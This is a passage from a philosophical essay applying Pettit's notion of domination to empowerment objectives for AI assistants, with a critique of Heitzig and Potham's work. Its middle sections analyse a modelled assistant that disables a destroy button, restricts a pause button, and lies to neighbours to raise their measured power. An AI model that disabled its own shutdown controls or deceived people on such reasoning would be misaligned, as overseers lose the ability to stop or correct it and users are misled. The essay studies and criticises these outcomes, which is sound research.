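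A measure closer to this view would take the minimum only over the policies that the assistant could adopt unchecked. In an example of Pettit's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob does not dominate her, because he has to answer to her for what he does. Another woman's brother might lock up her drinks on his own initiative and answer to nobody. If he also chooses to return the keys after a day, ordinary empowerment over two days is 1 bit for each woman, for the choice whether to drink. With the restricted minimum, Andrea still has 1 bit because the worst Bob can do unchecked is make her wait, but the other woman has 0 because her brother could refuse for good.

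Someone has to decide which checks are reliable, and that requires knowing about laws and contracts as well as locks. Pettit holds that organised groups can dominate people just as individuals can. If so, the relevant policies for an AI assistant include any that its maker could install without the user's agreement.

### A pause button and a destroy button

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that a person can pause with one button and destroy with another, but the assistant can enable or disable either button. The person has more power with the assistant's help than without it. Each working button adds 1 bit to that power, because the person can then also decide whether to press it.

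In the paper's derivation, the assistant keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button for most settings, because pausing removes its help only temporarily while destroying it removes that help permanently. The assistant also disables the pause button if it expects the person to use it too often, or if its help is worth too much. In one example, the person has 100 bits with the assistant's help and 90 without it, and the discount is 0.99. The assistant then keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to want it paused less than about one step in eleven.

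However, the proof does not use the penalty that the paper derives. The proof's penalty is the number of bits raised to a negative power, whereas in the simplest form of the paper's own objective, each extra bit halves the penalty. With the derived penalty, the assistant in the same example allows pauses in at most about one step in a thousand. If its help is worth only 2 bits, it allows pauses in up to about a third of steps. In that case, it enables the destroy button only if the person has less than about one chance in 1,200 of pressing it at each step (assuming they want it paused 5% of the time). The general result survives, but an assistant whose help is very valuable would rarely allow anyone to pause it.

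Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. A man who depends on a breathing machine may be glad that he can't switch it off by accident. But his choosing to have the switch locked is different from the machine locking it, much as Andrea's case is different from that of the woman whose brother took her keys. A person who can pause the assistant only while the assistant allows it is still subject to its discretion.

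Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, without a formal analysis, that the assistant might also mislead people about one another, as it did with the neighbours and their blocked drain. If clearing the drain would reopen a road and let each neighbour reach eight places instead of four, the lie that brings them all out to help raises each person's score from 2 bits to 3. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, just like removing one, so the assistant interferes with every neighbour while raising the power of each. The penalty that Heitzig and Potham suggest for false beliefs would also encourage the assistant to tell people what it predicts about them.

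### Planning to fail or turn hostile

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose a remedy for dependence. The assistant would plan with a world model in which it has a small chance, at each step, of ceasing to work. This should discourage it from making people rely too much on its presence. The model can also include a small chance that the assistant becomes permanently corrupt and starts to minimise people's power. The assistant would then have a reason, while it still works properly, to limit what it could do if corrupted.

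Suppose an assistant can either keep control of the locks in the hall or give the person the keys. Keeping control lets it open a ninth room that has no key. As in the previous section, the penalty is 1 divided by the number of goals the person is sure to attain. If the assistant keeps control, the penalty is 1/9 while it works properly and 1 if it turns hostile and locks every door. If it hands over the keys, the penalty is 1/8 in either case. Handing over the keys gives a lower expected penalty if the chance of the assistant turning hostile is more than 1 in 64.

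This avoids the worst-case measure's result for the robot that lifts the man out of bed. Without the robot, his penalty is 1/2. With it, the penalty is 1/8 normally and 1 if the robot acts against him, so the robot is worth having unless the chance of that is more than 3 in 7. Worst-case empowerment in effect sets that chance to 100%, and ordinary empowerment sets it to zero.

The designer still has to choose the chance of hostility, and Heitzig and Potham don't say how to set it. They haven't tested the remedy, and it addresses only one of Pettit's two grounds for concern. As the chance of hostility approaches zero, having the generous assistant again scores as well as having the keys, although the person's options still depend on the assistant's will.

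### Dependence that people accept

Suppose a woman with a progressive illness asks her husband to look after her, although she could have hired a carer. He dresses her and takes her wherever she wants to go, and he could stop tomorrow. She knows this, has thought it over and prefers this arrangement. If autonomy rests on endorsement, she may govern her life as fully as anyone else. Dworkin thought the same could be true of someone who wanted the discipline of a monastery. But if her husband could keep her from going anywhere, the unrestricted worst-case measure gives her 0 bits of empowerment.

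Critics of republicanism raise a similar objection about parents and children, whose relationship is valuable although parents have a great deal of unchecked power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a valuable relationship can have parts that aren't valuable. The objection works only if reducing parents' unchecked power, with everything else the same, would make the relationship worse. This is doubtful, since children's rights reduced parents' power and were an improvement. Similarly, a phone within reach and money of her own would make the woman less dependent without making her marriage worse.

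This reply is persuasive about the phone, but less persuasive as a claim about every guarantee. She may value her husband's staying partly because he could leave, and a husband who had no choice would be giving her something different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes non-domination as one good among others, which can conflict with them.

Kolodny is less troubled by dependence of this kind. According to Pettit, he objects mainly to relations in which one person ranks below another, and finds them less objectionable when they are brief, limited or easy to escape. He also holds that only individual human beings can stand in such relations, so on his view relying on a machine or the company behind it would not make the woman anyone's inferior. He allows, however, that being subject to an alien will may be objectionable in its own right.

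The kind master's slave might also say that he is content, so acceptance alone can't explain why her dependence seems compatible with autonomy and his doesn't. Unlike him, she could have chosen otherwise and can still change her mind. Suppose she could call an agency and have a carer replace her husband within a week, and he couldn't stop her from calling. He could then restrict her options for at most a week, so over a month her restricted worst-case score would be close to what she has with his help. The slave's score would be zero over any horizon, because he has nobody to call for help.
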